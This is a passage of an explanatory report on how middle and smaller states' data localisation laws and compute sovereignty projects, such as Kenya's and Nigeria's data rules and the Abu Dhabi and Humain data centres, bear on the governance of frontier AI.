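# How middle and smaller states' demands for control over data and computing shape the governance of frontier AI

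## What do data and compute sovereignty mean, and which rules for frontier AI do they affect?

Data sovereignty is a state's control over data about its people and institutions. Compute sovereignty is its control over the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI). Governments in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa want more of both, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest AI models and own most of the machines that train and run them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Washington think tank CNAS updated in August 2026, puts 90 per cent of the compute for the most advanced AI in those two countries.

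The rules that governments have written or proposed for the most capable AI operate through chips, data centres and testing bodies. A state that wants its own chips, data centres and tests therefore affects those rules, even if it doesn't intend to.

### Frontier AI and the machines behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, code, analyse images and do many other tasks, whereas older systems did one job. A model contains a large network of numerical settings called weights. Developers train it by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the network makes a mistake. Most of this training happens in a stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report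 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, which takes less computing and more human labour. Assembling the data, staff and machines for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Answering a question with a finished model, called inference, takes far less compute than training the model. But the total compute needed for inference grows with the number of users, and newer "reasoning" models use more per question because they work through long intermediate steps before they answer. A country that cannot train a frontier model may therefore still want many chips.

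Most of those chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, with the power, cooling and network links the chips need. Most AI developers and users rent time on them from a cloud company.

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can run it on suitable hardware. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, which they can withdraw. Other developers publish open-weight models, which nobody can recall once users have downloaded them.

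### Which states, and what they bring

The London research institute Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), describes middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI is developed, deployed and governed. Much of the literature applies the label only to rich economies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) object in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that wealth is the wrong criterion, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

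They define a middle power by its position instead. It has no frontier developer at home, but its market, regional influence or rules give it some control over how other countries' models are used. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold they take from California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada count as middle powers because outside estimates suggest that neither Mistral nor Cohere has trained a model that large. Each of these states must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Smaller states with little market weight face the same problem, so they belong in the same discussion.

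The three regions have different assets. Gulf states have money and cheap energy. Chatham House reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed investment in the CNAS index, which counts announced plans as well as money already spent. Southeast Asia has data-centre sites and network connections. Malaysia and Indonesia are among the leaders in new data centres in emerging markets, according to the IFC, the World Bank's arm for private investment, and many of the region's undersea cables land in Singapore. African states have very few AI chips, but they have a growing market of about 1.5 billion people, minerals such as Congolese cobalt, and 54 of the 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly.

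### Data localisation, residency and sovereignty

Data residency, data localisation and data sovereignty mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Data residency means that data is stored on servers in a given country, perhaps only because a customer asked for that. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country, or a restriction on sending it abroad. Data sovereignty concerns whose authority over the data prevails.

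Suppose a health ministry in Jakarta keeps patient records in an American cloud company's data centre outside the city. The records have Indonesian residency, and if Indonesian law requires them to be stored in the country, that law is a localisation rule. Indonesia's authority over the records is still not exclusive, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. The ministry could encrypt the records and keep the keys, a measure that S&P Global, the financial data company, treats as crucial to sovereignty. Encryption works well for storage but less well for AI, since a model normally has to read a record unencrypted to answer a question about it.

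A state's own law can also govern data stored abroad. In a data embassy, the host state agrees that another state's law will govern data held on its soil.

Data localisation measures restrict the movement of data across national borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) links them to what the political scientist Stephen Krasner called interdependence sovereignty, the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, counts 77 localisation measures in East Asia and the Pacific up to 2024, 71 in sub-Saharan Africa and 3 in North America, though the count doesn't reflect how strict each measure is. Localisation also creates demand for chips within a country, because a ministry that may not send its records abroad can only process them with a model that runs at home.

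### Three levels of compute sovereignty

A data centre at home settles less than it seems to. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the idea into three levels:

- **Territory:** how much AI compute a country has on its soil.
- **Provider:** the nationality of the companies that own the data centres.
- **Chip maker:** the nationality of the companies whose chips do the work.

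A census of nine public cloud companies with roughly 70 per cent of the world market found 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, spread across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of those countries, 24 had chips suited to training models and nine could only run them. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. South Africa was the only African country with any.

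Ownership was even more concentrated, with American companies running 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, and American designs accounted for more than 95 per cent of the chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so even the United States depends on foreign manufacturing.

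The figure of 33 countries comes from a mid-2025 census that covers only large public clouds. The census records which kinds of chip each region offers but not how many. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges this limit of the method. The census also leaves out government machines, private clusters and every local cloud company in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa. It gives a fair picture of who dominates the market but is a poor guide to how much computing power any one country has.

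*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a wider but rougher survey, found a similar pattern across 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56 per cent. The team could not identify an operator for more than a third of the total value, so the true American share could be higher.

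The operator's nationality matters because international law gives states more than one ground for jurisdiction. A host state can regulate what happens on its territory, and the operator's home state can regulate its own companies wherever they work, so both can claim jurisdiction over the same building. Richardson and colleagues note that which claim prevails in practice depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

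One project in the CNAS index puts all this together. Abu Dhabi's government has sponsored a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" with more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs, and Deloitte, a partner in the project, has presented it as a way to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. The machines stand on Emirati soil, partly on infrastructure from the local group G42. The cloud operator is Oracle, an American company, and the chips are American. The project meets a localisation demand in full and achieves sovereignty on territory, but the UAE still depends on the United States for the cloud service and for the chips. (Oracle was not among the nine companies in the Oxford census, so this cluster does not appear there.)

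Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the level that matters most depends on what a government fears. Territory matters most if it fears slow or interrupted service, the provider if it fears foreign court orders, and the chip maker if it fears being cut off from new hardware.

### What these states want, and how they pursue it

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on research and a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies three motives for seeking AI sovereignty. Governments want to manage their dependence on foreign suppliers and to resist "extractivism", in which foreign companies take a country's data, labour or minerals and keep most of the value. They also want AI that suits local languages and conditions. Shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or runaway AI agents have rarely been central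 to these debates. When Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, foreign reaction focused more on the American "kill switch" than on the model's capabilities.

The memo summarises discussions among experts from civil society, industry and universities, not a survey of governments. Chatham House drew a compatible list of motives from published national strategies: security, economic growth, better public services, room for manoeuvre between the United States and China, and national values. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models for local languages fit this list. Chatham House sees only the United States and China as seeking to dominate the frontier. None of the middle powers it compares is African, so the evidence about motives is thinner for Africa.

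The Stanford and Carnegie group suggests that "AI agency" would describe the aim better than "AI sovereignty". By agency it means "a country's ability to execute choices in line with national interests". The Abu Dhabi cluster shows why the term is appealing. Judged by who owns and makes the parts, the project is only partly sovereign, but the UAE chose its partners and got the capacity it wanted. However, agency is much harder to measure than the origin of a chip, because a government's freedom to choose shows only when a supplier refuses it something.

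Chatham House sets out four strategies for gaining that kind of control.

A state can specialise and make itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands holds that position through the company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. This strategy requires heavy investment and a correct guess about what will be scarce in ten years.

A state can align with one superpower in return for preferential access. The UAE did so as the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme, and Chatham House thinks it bargained well. But an aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change, and it loses access to the rival superpower's technology.

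A state can pool money, rules and purchasing power with others, as European Union members do. Chatham House suggests that Gulf states could use their energy resources to do this. Pooling requires partners to trust each other and keep their agreements.

Or it can hedge, as Singapore and Japan do, by buying from several suppliers and building independence only in the most critical areas. A state that hedges needs skilled staff to make the parts work together, and each supplier may suspect it of favouring the others.

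In practice, states combine these strategies. Saudi Arabia has signed major AI deals with the United States and set up a state company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic models, while Huawei's cloud business supports government computing there. Not every state can choose freely among the strategies, because most of them depend on a country having something to trade, and some countries probably do not, according to the Stanford and Carnegie memo.

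### Three regimes and a test

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may be sent to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, which it ranks largely by total processing performance (a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles).

Compute know-your-customer rules would require data centre and cloud operators to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute and, in some versions, to report them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues for such rules on the grounds that most AI developers cannot afford their own data centres and so rent compute, mainly from American companies already subject to American law.

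AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Several cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied has the power to act on its findings.

Concern about catastrophic risk seldom drives sovereignty demands, so they affect these regimes mostly as a side effect, and a policy's stated aim is a poor guide to its impact. Its effect on coverage is a better guide. A demand strengthens a regime if it brings more chips, customers or models under common checks than would otherwise be covered. It fragments the regime if it opens gaps where nobody checks, or creates duties that a company cannot meet at the same time.

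A host state might require every cloud operator on its soil, including local companies, to identify its large customers and keep the records in the country. This would strengthen know-your-customer rules by covering customers who were previously anonymous. But if the same law forbids operators to pass those records to a foreign government, an American operator with a reporting duty at home has to break one law or the other. A demand for sovereignty can also affect some rules differently from others. A state that insists on running its own data centre may take customers out of sight of American cloud companies, yet accept chip inspections as a condition of an export licence.

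## What do data localisation laws require, and do they reach frontier models?

Most data localisation laws affect how people in a country use a frontier model but have little effect on how a company abroad builds one. The laws cover records that hospitals, banks and ministries hold. When a doctor or clerk types such a record into a model that runs abroad, the record leaves the country, and the strictness of local rules determines whether that is legal. A developer in California who trains a model on text from the open web mostly doesn't use these records.

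### From safeguards to bans

The loosest rules let personal data (information about an identifiable person) leave the country if it is protected at the destination. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 works this way, and the directive implementing it took effect on 19 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission's General Application and Implementation Directive* lists the grounds for sending data abroad: an adequacy decision (an official finding that the destination protects data well enough), an approved transfer instrument, or another lawful basis in the Act. The directive also ended Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria*, so guides based on that regulation are out of date.

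Saudi Arabia and the UAE have similar general privacy laws. Both date from 2021, and Saudi Arabia amended its law in 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *The Middle East's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security*). They permit transfers to countries with adequate protection, or under other conditions such as contractual guarantees. A separate 2019 UAE law requires health records to stay in the country unless the health ministry has made an exception.

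Kenya also permits most transfers with safeguards, but it requires organisations to keep a copy at home when the data matters to the state. Regulation 26, in Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), covers civil registration, elections, public finance, protected computer systems, basic education, and primary and secondary health care. An organisation that handles personal data for one of these purposes must process it on a server in Kenya or "store at least one serving copy" there. A clinic can therefore run its records system abroad if it keeps a copy in Kenya. The minister can also impose the duty on an organisation that processes other data abroad, if it has failed to deal with a breach and has obstructed the regulator.

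Rwanda's 2021 privacy law requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the regulator has certified them to store it elsewhere.

Nigeria is now adding stricter rules for data it regards as sovereign. Templars' *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes four tiers. Data holders must host and process classified data, the tier for critical infrastructure and national security, only in Nigeria, with encryption keys that the government controls. They must store highly sensitive data, which includes health, biometric and financial records, in Nigeria but may process it in approved environments. Routine administrative records may sit on hybrid systems if the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) authorises it, and public information may go anywhere. These duties apply only to data formally designated as sovereign. A mandatory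 cloud guideline that NITDA (2026) approved in August takes effect on 1 January 2027 and addresses federal, state and local bodies as well as cloud and data centre companies.

Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their electronic data inside the country unless the necessary storage technology is unavailable there. Private operators may do this abroad if the authorities can still supervise them. Indonesia's 2022 privacy law is looser and relies on safeguards, but according to the OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, by December 2025 the government had neither issued the rules for transfers nor set up the supervisory authority. Indonesian companies therefore had no official criteria for transferring data under the 2022 law.

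Vietnam has two overlapping laws. The Data Law, in force since July 2025, covers "core" and "important" data, both broadly defined, and an organisation needs a ministry's approval to send core data abroad. The Personal Data Protection Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a lighter procedure, in which the organisation files an impact assessment within 60 days of the first transfer. A company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to 5 per cent of its previous year's revenue, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's New Personal Data Protection Law* (2025).

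The duties form a rough scale, and a single country can appear on several rungs because it treats different data differently.

| Duty | Examples | Effect on use of a model hosted abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer with safeguards | Nigeria and Kenya (most personal data); Saudi Arabia and the UAE (general privacy laws); Vietnam (personal data, with an assessment to file) | Legal once the paperwork is in order |
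| Local copy | Kenya (health, education, elections and other state interests) | Legal if a duplicate stays at home |
| Local storage | Rwanda (without a certificate); Nigeria (highly sensitive sovereign data) | Main records stay; processing abroad needs permission |
| Local processing | Indonesia (public bodies); Nigeria (classified data) | Illegal for this data; the model has to run at home |
| Ban, or approval case by case | Vietnam (core data) | Illegal until a ministry agrees |

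In the ten Southeast Asian countries that the OECD examined, the number of localisation measures rose from two in 2012 to 12 in 2023. Ten of the 12 were of the strictest type, which requires data to be stored and processed locally and forbids transfers abroad or allows them only by special permission. Indonesia had five. But the strictest measures mostly apply to particular sectors, above all government, finance and cloud computing, while the milder ones tend to cover the whole economy. A ministry and a marketing agency in Jakarta can therefore face very different rules for the same AI service.

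### Which parts of an AI system the laws touch

Frontier models are trained largely on public text, so a rule about where a ministry keeps its files hardly affects their training data, though ordinary privacy duties may apply. Kenya's regulations require an organisation that collects personal data indirectly, including from "publications or databases", to inform the person within fourteen days. A developer that scraped millions of web pages could not realistically notify every Kenyan named on them. The duty shows how badly privacy law fits web-scale training, but it does not require any data to stay in Kenya.

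Localisation matters much more in fine-tuning, when an organisation adapts an existing model with its own examples. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters might supply 100,000 old ones. Sending them to a developer abroad would be a bulk transfer of health data, which a local-processing rule prohibits, so the hospital would have to have the model fine-tuned within the country.

Prompts raise the same issue in small pieces. Kenya's regulator states in the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026) that processing personal data in a cloud with servers outside Kenya is a cross-border transfer. Each question that contains a patient's details therefore counts. So do the logs, which developers commonly keep for a time in order to detect misuse. The guidance requires the recipient to delete or return the data when the contract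 ends. It also prohibits the recipient from passing data on for its own purposes, and "product improvement" is among the examples. (A cloud operator's records of who its customers are can also be personal data, so a duty to report customers to a foreign government can collide with the same transfer rules.)

Whether localisation laws restrict test data depends on where the cases come from. A government laboratory that checks a foreign model with real patient files transfers those files, but it can avoid transferring personal data by writing fictional cases in Hausa or Vietnamese, and the results may be just as useful. Strict localisation is therefore a smaller obstacle to safety testing than it first appears.

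Model weights are the hardest part to classify. The laws govern information about people or information important to the state, and a file of numerical settings isn't obviously either. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a regulator could argue that a model fine-tuned on patient letters contains parts of those letters. The definitions in Kenya's guidance don't settle whether weights are covered. In any case, weights mostly enter these countries from abroad, and restrictions on sending data out don't prevent that.

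These data laws affect frontier AI by narrowing users' choice of models, though none limits how capable a model may be or requires anyone to test it for dangerous abilities. Where a model has to run inside the country, an organisation can download an open-weight model or persuade a developer to install a private one in a local data centre. The original developer of a downloaded open-weight model does not see the prompts and cannot cut off a user who misuses it. The developer of a locally installed private model can do both if the contract provides for it, but this option requires suitable chips in the country and a developer willing to make the effort for that customer. A strict law in a small market will therefore probably push users towards open-weight models and away from developers' checks.

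### Three hospitals

If a doctor at a private hospital in Hanoi pastes a patient's discharge letter into an assistant that runs on a model in Virginia, that is a cross-border transfer under Vietnamese law. Rajah & Tann Asia summarise the legal definition as including the processing of data collected in Vietnam "using platforms located outside of Vietnam". The hospital must submit an impact assessment within 60 days. For ordinary personal data it need not wait for an answer, so the doctor can start using the tool on the first day.

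Conventus Law lists exemptions for transfers by state agencies, cloud storage of employees' data, and people who transfer their own data. None of these covers the private hospital's patient records, but the last would let the patient paste the same letter into the same assistant at home without any filing.

The answer could change if the hospital's database counts as core data, because the ministry would then have to approve the transfer first. It could also change under Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law and a 2022 decree, which the OECD, as of April 2025, counted together as a localisation measure for personal data in all sectors. A prudent hospital would therefore keep its main records in Vietnam and send only what each query needs.

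Compliance in Vietnam looks weak. Index.vn's *Less than 20 percent of cross-border personal data impact assessments meet standards* (2026) attributes that figure to Vietnamese regulators. This is a single press report, but the low pass rate is plausible because organisations can begin transfers before anyone reviews their assessments. A defective assessment therefore doesn't stop the data from being transferred.

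In Lagos, a private hospital using the same assistant would need one of the Data Protection Act's grounds for sending data abroad, perhaps an approved contract with the provider. If its records are formally designated as highly sensitive sovereign data, they must be stored in Nigeria, though a model may process them in an approved environment. The hospital could then use the American model only if the provider's data centre had that approval.

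Kenya's regulator has published a very similar example. A Kenyan hospital uses an electronic records system with servers in "country X", and it meets the localisation duty by keeping an accurate, up-to-date copy of the data. Health data is sensitive under Kenyan law, so the hospital also needs the patient's explicit consent and confirmation of safeguards. For each transfer, it must record the date and time, the recipient, the reason and the data involved, so a busy hospital needs software that logs every query. The written agreement should give the hospital unlimited access to verify the recipient's data protection systems. A rural clinic is unlikely to get that term from a large American cloud company, which may be a bigger obstacle than the duty to keep a copy.

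### Data embassies

A country with few data centres can try to keep its legal authority over data while storing the data abroad, in a "data embassy". Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces these to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer them widely. Its communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

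Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three types of hub. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that in the simplest, the Private Hub, a foreign government (the "Guest Country") would be the sole operator. In an Extended Hub, a company would operate the centre under an agreement with the Guest Country. In a Virtual Hub, an approved service provider would host customers whose data comes under the law of a designated foreign state. Foreign governments could therefore take part directly, and companies could take part with the consent of the states concerned.

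The foreign state's courts would issue any order to disclose or preserve the data. Under the draft, Saudi authorities would be expected to help those courts with Virtual Hubs. A Saudi prosecutor who wanted the data would have to ask the foreign state.

A data embassy gives smaller states limited protection, because the agreement binds only the governments that make it. If an American company operated the hub, American authorities could still use the CLOUD Act to demand data from that company. Kenya's localisation rule requires a data centre "located in Kenya", so the government would have to change the rule before it could use a data embassy in Riyadh for health or election records.

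Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts expected embassy status under the draft law to help Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that US controls then restricted. Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips to the kingdom while the law was still a draft, so the sale did not depend on it.

The draft appears to have gone no further. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted, and news coverage up to early December 2026 does not report its enactment. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists other measures that Saudi regulators produced within a few months: a Responsible AI Policy, a data monetisation policy and three draft consultations under the privacy law.

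### What localisation costs and what it buys

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from a 2025 study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, which projects that exports would rise by 3.6 per cent and world output by 1.8 per cent if every country let data cross borders with safeguards. Because the projection assumes that all countries change their rules together, it doesn't measure what Indonesia loses from Regulation 71 or what Nigeria would gain by dropping its cloud policy. The study associates economic losses both with strict rules on data transfers and with having no rules, so it supports laws like Nigeria's 2023 Act over having no law.

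Studies of actual firms and markets reach similar conclusions with less certainty. Ferracane, Kren and van der Marel (2020) linked stricter data rules to lower productivity among firms and industries that rely heavily on data. The OECD notes that this effect was more robust for limits on using data at home than for limits on sending it abroad, which weakens the case against localisation. Other work by Ferracane and van der Marel associates restrictions with less trade in data-intensive services. The study closest to AI, Sun and Trefler (2023), found that AI increased trade in mobile apps and that restrictive data rules reduced that gain. None of these studies isolates the cost of running a large language model in a small country under a localisation rule, and that cost depends mostly on chips and electricity.

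There is less evidence on how localisation affects security. The OECD lists greater security risks, higher prices and fewer services among its possible effects, but its Southeast Asian chapter does not quantify them. Kenya's requirement to keep a copy of data could improve or weaken security. A second copy gives attackers another target, but it also protects a hospital if a foreign provider fails or withdraws.

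Supporters of localisation also make economic claims. A defence of Nigerian local hosting in Nigeria Communications Week lists lower costs, less money leaving the country, new jobs and higher tax revenue, but gives no estimates. Some of these gains are likely, since requiring data to stay in the country creates customers for local data centres. But those customers pay for the gains, and if local hosting were already cheaper, most would have chosen it without a law.

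A stronger argument for localisation is lawful access. A regulator investigating a bank or a leak of patient files needs to see the records, and Kenya's guidance warns that cooperation between national regulators is often slow. The OECD argues that a state can set conditions on access and security without requiring local storage. That works for a government that can make a foreign company comply. A company may ignore an access duty imposed by a small market that cannot seriously threaten it, but officials there can visit a server in the capital. For such states localisation is a substitute for enforcement power, which is perhaps the best explanation of why they accept its costs.

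Protection from foreign warrants is a weaker reason for a rule that only requires local storage, because the CLOUD Act applies to American companies wherever their servers are. Nigeria's top tier addresses this more directly by requiring government-controlled encryption keys as well as local hosting.

Kenya's limits on what a recipient may do with patient records address the fear that foreign companies will extract value from local data, but storing a copy on a Nairobi server does not. Governments that worry mainly about unpaid use of their citizens' data would probably get more from enforcing conditions on transfers than from adopting stricter localisation rules. Enforcement is difficult, though, as Vietnam's backlog of poor assessments suggests.

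### The ASEAN agreement

Southeast Asian governments have also begun to negotiate common limits on these restrictions. On 14 November 2026, members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila, after talks that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, and replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. It enters into force 180 days after signature, in mid-May 2027.

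The members' rules on data transfers differ widely. The OECD found that Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand allow transfers under known safeguards, while Brunei, Indonesia and Vietnam tend to decide case by case, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have little regulation. Cambodia has circulated a draft that the OECD understands would forbid transfers. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries that are ready can go ahead together in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, and others can join later. Indonesia and Vietnam can therefore sign without immediately opening the sectors they regulate most strictly.

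Before ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement was signed, the British trade association techUK expected it to ban "unnecessary" localisation, which would leave room for the rest (*ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*). The effect of such a ban depends on who judges necessity, and earlier trade agreements differ sharply on this. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which joins ASEAN with China, Japan and others, lets a state protect "essential security interests" as it sees fit, and other members may not dispute its decision. The trans-Pacific trade pact, CPTPP, allows only restrictions that are no greater than the objective requires. Indonesia could keep its public-sector rule unchanged under the first approach, but might have to defend the rule under the second. The United States has pressed for limits on localisation in its own trade agreements,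 so some of these governments face similar demands from outside the region.

The agreement binds only its members, so it gives the Hanoi doctor no new right to send a patient's letter to Virginia. It could matter if the same model ran in Singapore or Malaysia, where foreign companies have built many data centres. If Vietnam and Malaysia agreed to let health data move between them under common safeguards, an American developer with machines in Johor could serve Vietnamese hospitals under regional rules. The agreement's main effect on frontier AI may be to give developers a reason to place their models inside the region.

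## What do the Gulf, Southeast Asian and African states want to build, and who controls the result?

A developer can run its models in a region only if the region has data centres with suitable chips. Gulf states are building very large ones with American partners, Malaysia has quickly attracted foreign operators, and most African countries still have no sizeable AI cluster. Governments in all three regions have announced far more computing capacity than is operating today.

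Companies describe these projects in megawatts (MW), the electrical power a site can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. One recent order allows a rough conversion into chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and develop up to 84 MW. If both figures describe the same machines, each GPU needs about 3 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and 1 GW would power about 320,000 of them. Older chips draw less, so this is only a guide.

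### The Abu Dhabi campus

In its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, the UAE government set out to attract AI companies and use the technology across public services. It also hopes AI will earn money as the economy moves away from oil.

The main project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42 leads the work. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company, so it is hard to separate G42 from the state.

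The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building it and Nvidia is supplying its GB300 chips, but OpenAI and Oracle will run it jointly, according to Converge Digest. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years.

The first 200 MW is running late. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the opening date. By September Khazna was promising the fourth quarter, according to a Bloomberg (2026) report that the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah carried in Arabic. On 8 December Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and equipment before customers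 use them. Nineteen months after the announcement, the campus has buildings for 4 per cent of its planned capacity, and none of it is in service. That is quick for a project of this size, but the 5 GW figure is a poor guide to the computing power the UAE has now. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

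The partners describe the customers differently. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished gigawatt of capacity could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. UAE Preferred describes the site as dedicated to supplying American companies. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. A country of about 11 million people is unlikely to use the full capacity of 300,000 GPUs by itself, so most of it will probably serve customers abroad.

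The Abu Dhabi project depends on foreign tenants as well as foreign chips. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, according to Bloomberg, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned in the same report that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but that the projects risk becoming high-tech property with no servers inside unless Western cloud companies make long-term commitments.

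### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI, published in 2020, aimed to rank the country among the world's top 15 in AI by 2030. The government now pursues that target mainly through Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity and says the war with Iran has not delayed the plan. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in 2025 that it would have 1.9 GW by 2030 and reach its full planned capacity around 2034.

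Humain's projects are at very different stages:

- **Running:** a cluster of AMD's MI355X chips with Cisco networking, which serves customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*.
- **Under construction:** the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, which Humain is building with the developer DataVolt, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
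- **At tender in October 2026:** a 100 MW site in Riyadh with an option to double it, for an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).
- **In early planning:** a 6 GW campus, for which a contractor won the infrastructure work in September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor joins before the design is complete.
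- **Announced:** a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI, and the purchase of 600,000 Nvidia chips.

At the Riyadh tender's rate of $1 billion per 100 MW, engineering and construction for the full 6 GW would cost about $60 billion. Stargate UAE's budget is three times as high per megawatt, probably because it includes the chips, and at that rate 6 GW would cost $180 billion. In September Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, and in November it signed $667 million in financing deals with Infra, the Saudi infrastructure fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Together these sums equal about 5 per cent of the lower estimate. Most of the 6 GW depends on money Humain has yet to raise and customers it has yet to sign.

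Humain's customers so far are largely foreign. Of the 84 MW in its Nvidia order, 50 MW is for an American customer that Humain has not named (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The first customer at its Neom campus is Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). American cloud companies are also building in Saudi Arabia under their own names. Microsoft promised to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026, and Amazon has promised up to 50 MW of AI capacity by 2028.

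Qatar started later and has made less progress. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025, and Qai formed a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The $20 billion is a commitment, like most of the figures above.

### Reliance on Nvidia

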